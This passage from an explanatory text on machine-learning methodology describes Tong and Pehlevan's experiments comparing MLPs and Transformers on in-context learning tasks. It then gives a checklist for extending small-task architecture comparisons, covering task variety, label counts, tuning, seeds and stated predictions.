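followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. Each x was a list of eight numbers. The hidden weights β changed from one input to the next, so the network had to infer them from the pairs it had just received. Tong and Pehlevan compared architectures by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. With enough computation, MLPs and Transformers both came close to the lowest possible average error, although Transformers did slightly better with less.

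The MLP no longer matched the Transformers when the inputs contained more examples. Beyond 64 pairs, the MLP failed to learn the task, and its error approached that of always answering zero. Transformers stayed near the best possible error, with some instability on long inputs. An input with 64 pairs and a new x contains 584 numbers, and an MLP has separate first-layer weights for each of them. It probably has to learn from the data that a pair means the same thing wherever it appears. An MLP-Mixer, which applies the same small MLP at every position, did not have this problem with long inputs.

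The effect of input length varied by task. Ordinary MLPs handled long inputs about as well as Transformers when classifying a point by finding similar labelled points in the input. MLPs did better than Transformers on several tasks about relations between points. In one, the network had to identify which of six points lay away from the rest. After training with the odd point at a distance of 5, MLPs still found it at greater distances, while the Transformer's accuracy fell.

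These experiments refute the claim that in-context learning requires attention, because a single success without attention is enough to do so. They are much weaker evidence that the two architectures are generally interchangeable. Even when both networks approach the best possible error, one might still need more data than the other.

The experiments could not measure that difference well, because the networks had unlimited new examples. Tong and Pehlevan note that this favours MLPs and that Transformers might dominate with limited data. They found a hint of this when they trained networks on only a fixed set of hidden weights β. Networks could memorise the set and do badly on new weights, but Transformers switched from memorising to inferring β with a somewhat smaller set than MLPs needed. Equal performance on short artificial inputs is little reason to expect equal results on language,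 where examples are limited and inputs are long.

### Checks for a small-task comparison

These cases suggest several checks before extending a conclusion about architectures to other tasks or to larger networks.

- **Use several families of tasks.** The families should differ in ways that could matter to the explanation. Two versions of question formation would not have exposed the problem that verb agreement did, and it took random juntas to show that success on noisy parity was unusual. If the claim is about long inputs, at least one task needs them.

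- **Vary the number of labels.** The experimenter can vary both the total number of examples and the number that rule out one of the competing rules. If one network abandons the linear question rule after ten such examples and another needs a thousand, the two differ in the strength of their bias, even if both follow the linear rule with none.

- **Tune every baseline and match its size.** No single match is perfect, so it helps to report more than one kind and to test several depths. Each architecture should get the same number of tuning trials and the same chance of pretraining, and training should continue long enough to see whether answers on the probes are still changing.

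- **Run many seeds and report their spread.** One of McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks chose the main auxiliary between 17% and 90% of the time, depending on the seed. If 30% of an architecture's runs generalise hierarchically, three runs will miss this completely about a third of the time, and ten runs about 3% of the time.

- **State a prediction before the larger test.** It should name the architecture expected to lead, the measure, the approximate size of the gap and a result that would count against the explanation. For example, someone who attributes a Transformer's advantage to long inputs could predict that it will grow with input length and nearly vanish on short ones. The large-scale test of Canon layers would have been more convincing with a dated prediction of this kind for every comparison.
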